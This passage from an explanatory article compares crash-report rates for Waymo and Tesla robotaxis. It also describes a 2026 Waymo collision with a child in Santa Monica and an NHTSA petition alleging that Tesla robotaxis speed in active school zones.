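Dividing Waymo's 200 million miles by the 2,700 reports that Motorhead attributes to Waymo and Zoox gives about one report per 74,000 miles, close to Tesla's one per 80,000. This rough figure makes Waymo look worse because it includes Zoox's reports and older ones from before NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold. Still, it suggests that a crash every 80,000 miles isn't alarming by itself when the reports include damage as minor as scraped mirrors. Severity and fault matter more, but outsiders can judge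 them only if the crash narratives are public.

The details of a crash can make it look less serious than it first sounds. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked SUV. CBS News reported that the child suffered minor injuries and that, according to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also said a human driver would probably have hit the child at twice the speed, though that claim is based on the company's own model.

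### The school-zone petition

Crash reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a file on 9 October covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries.

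Three videos can show that the error happens but not how often. The error matters because a slower car is much less likely to kill a child it hits, and it could affect every car in the fleet if Tesla's software misses the signs or flashing lights that mark an active school zone. School zones are mostly active in the morning and afternoon, so the petition has little bearing on evening rides. NHTSA has so far agreed only to evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the request for an investigation.
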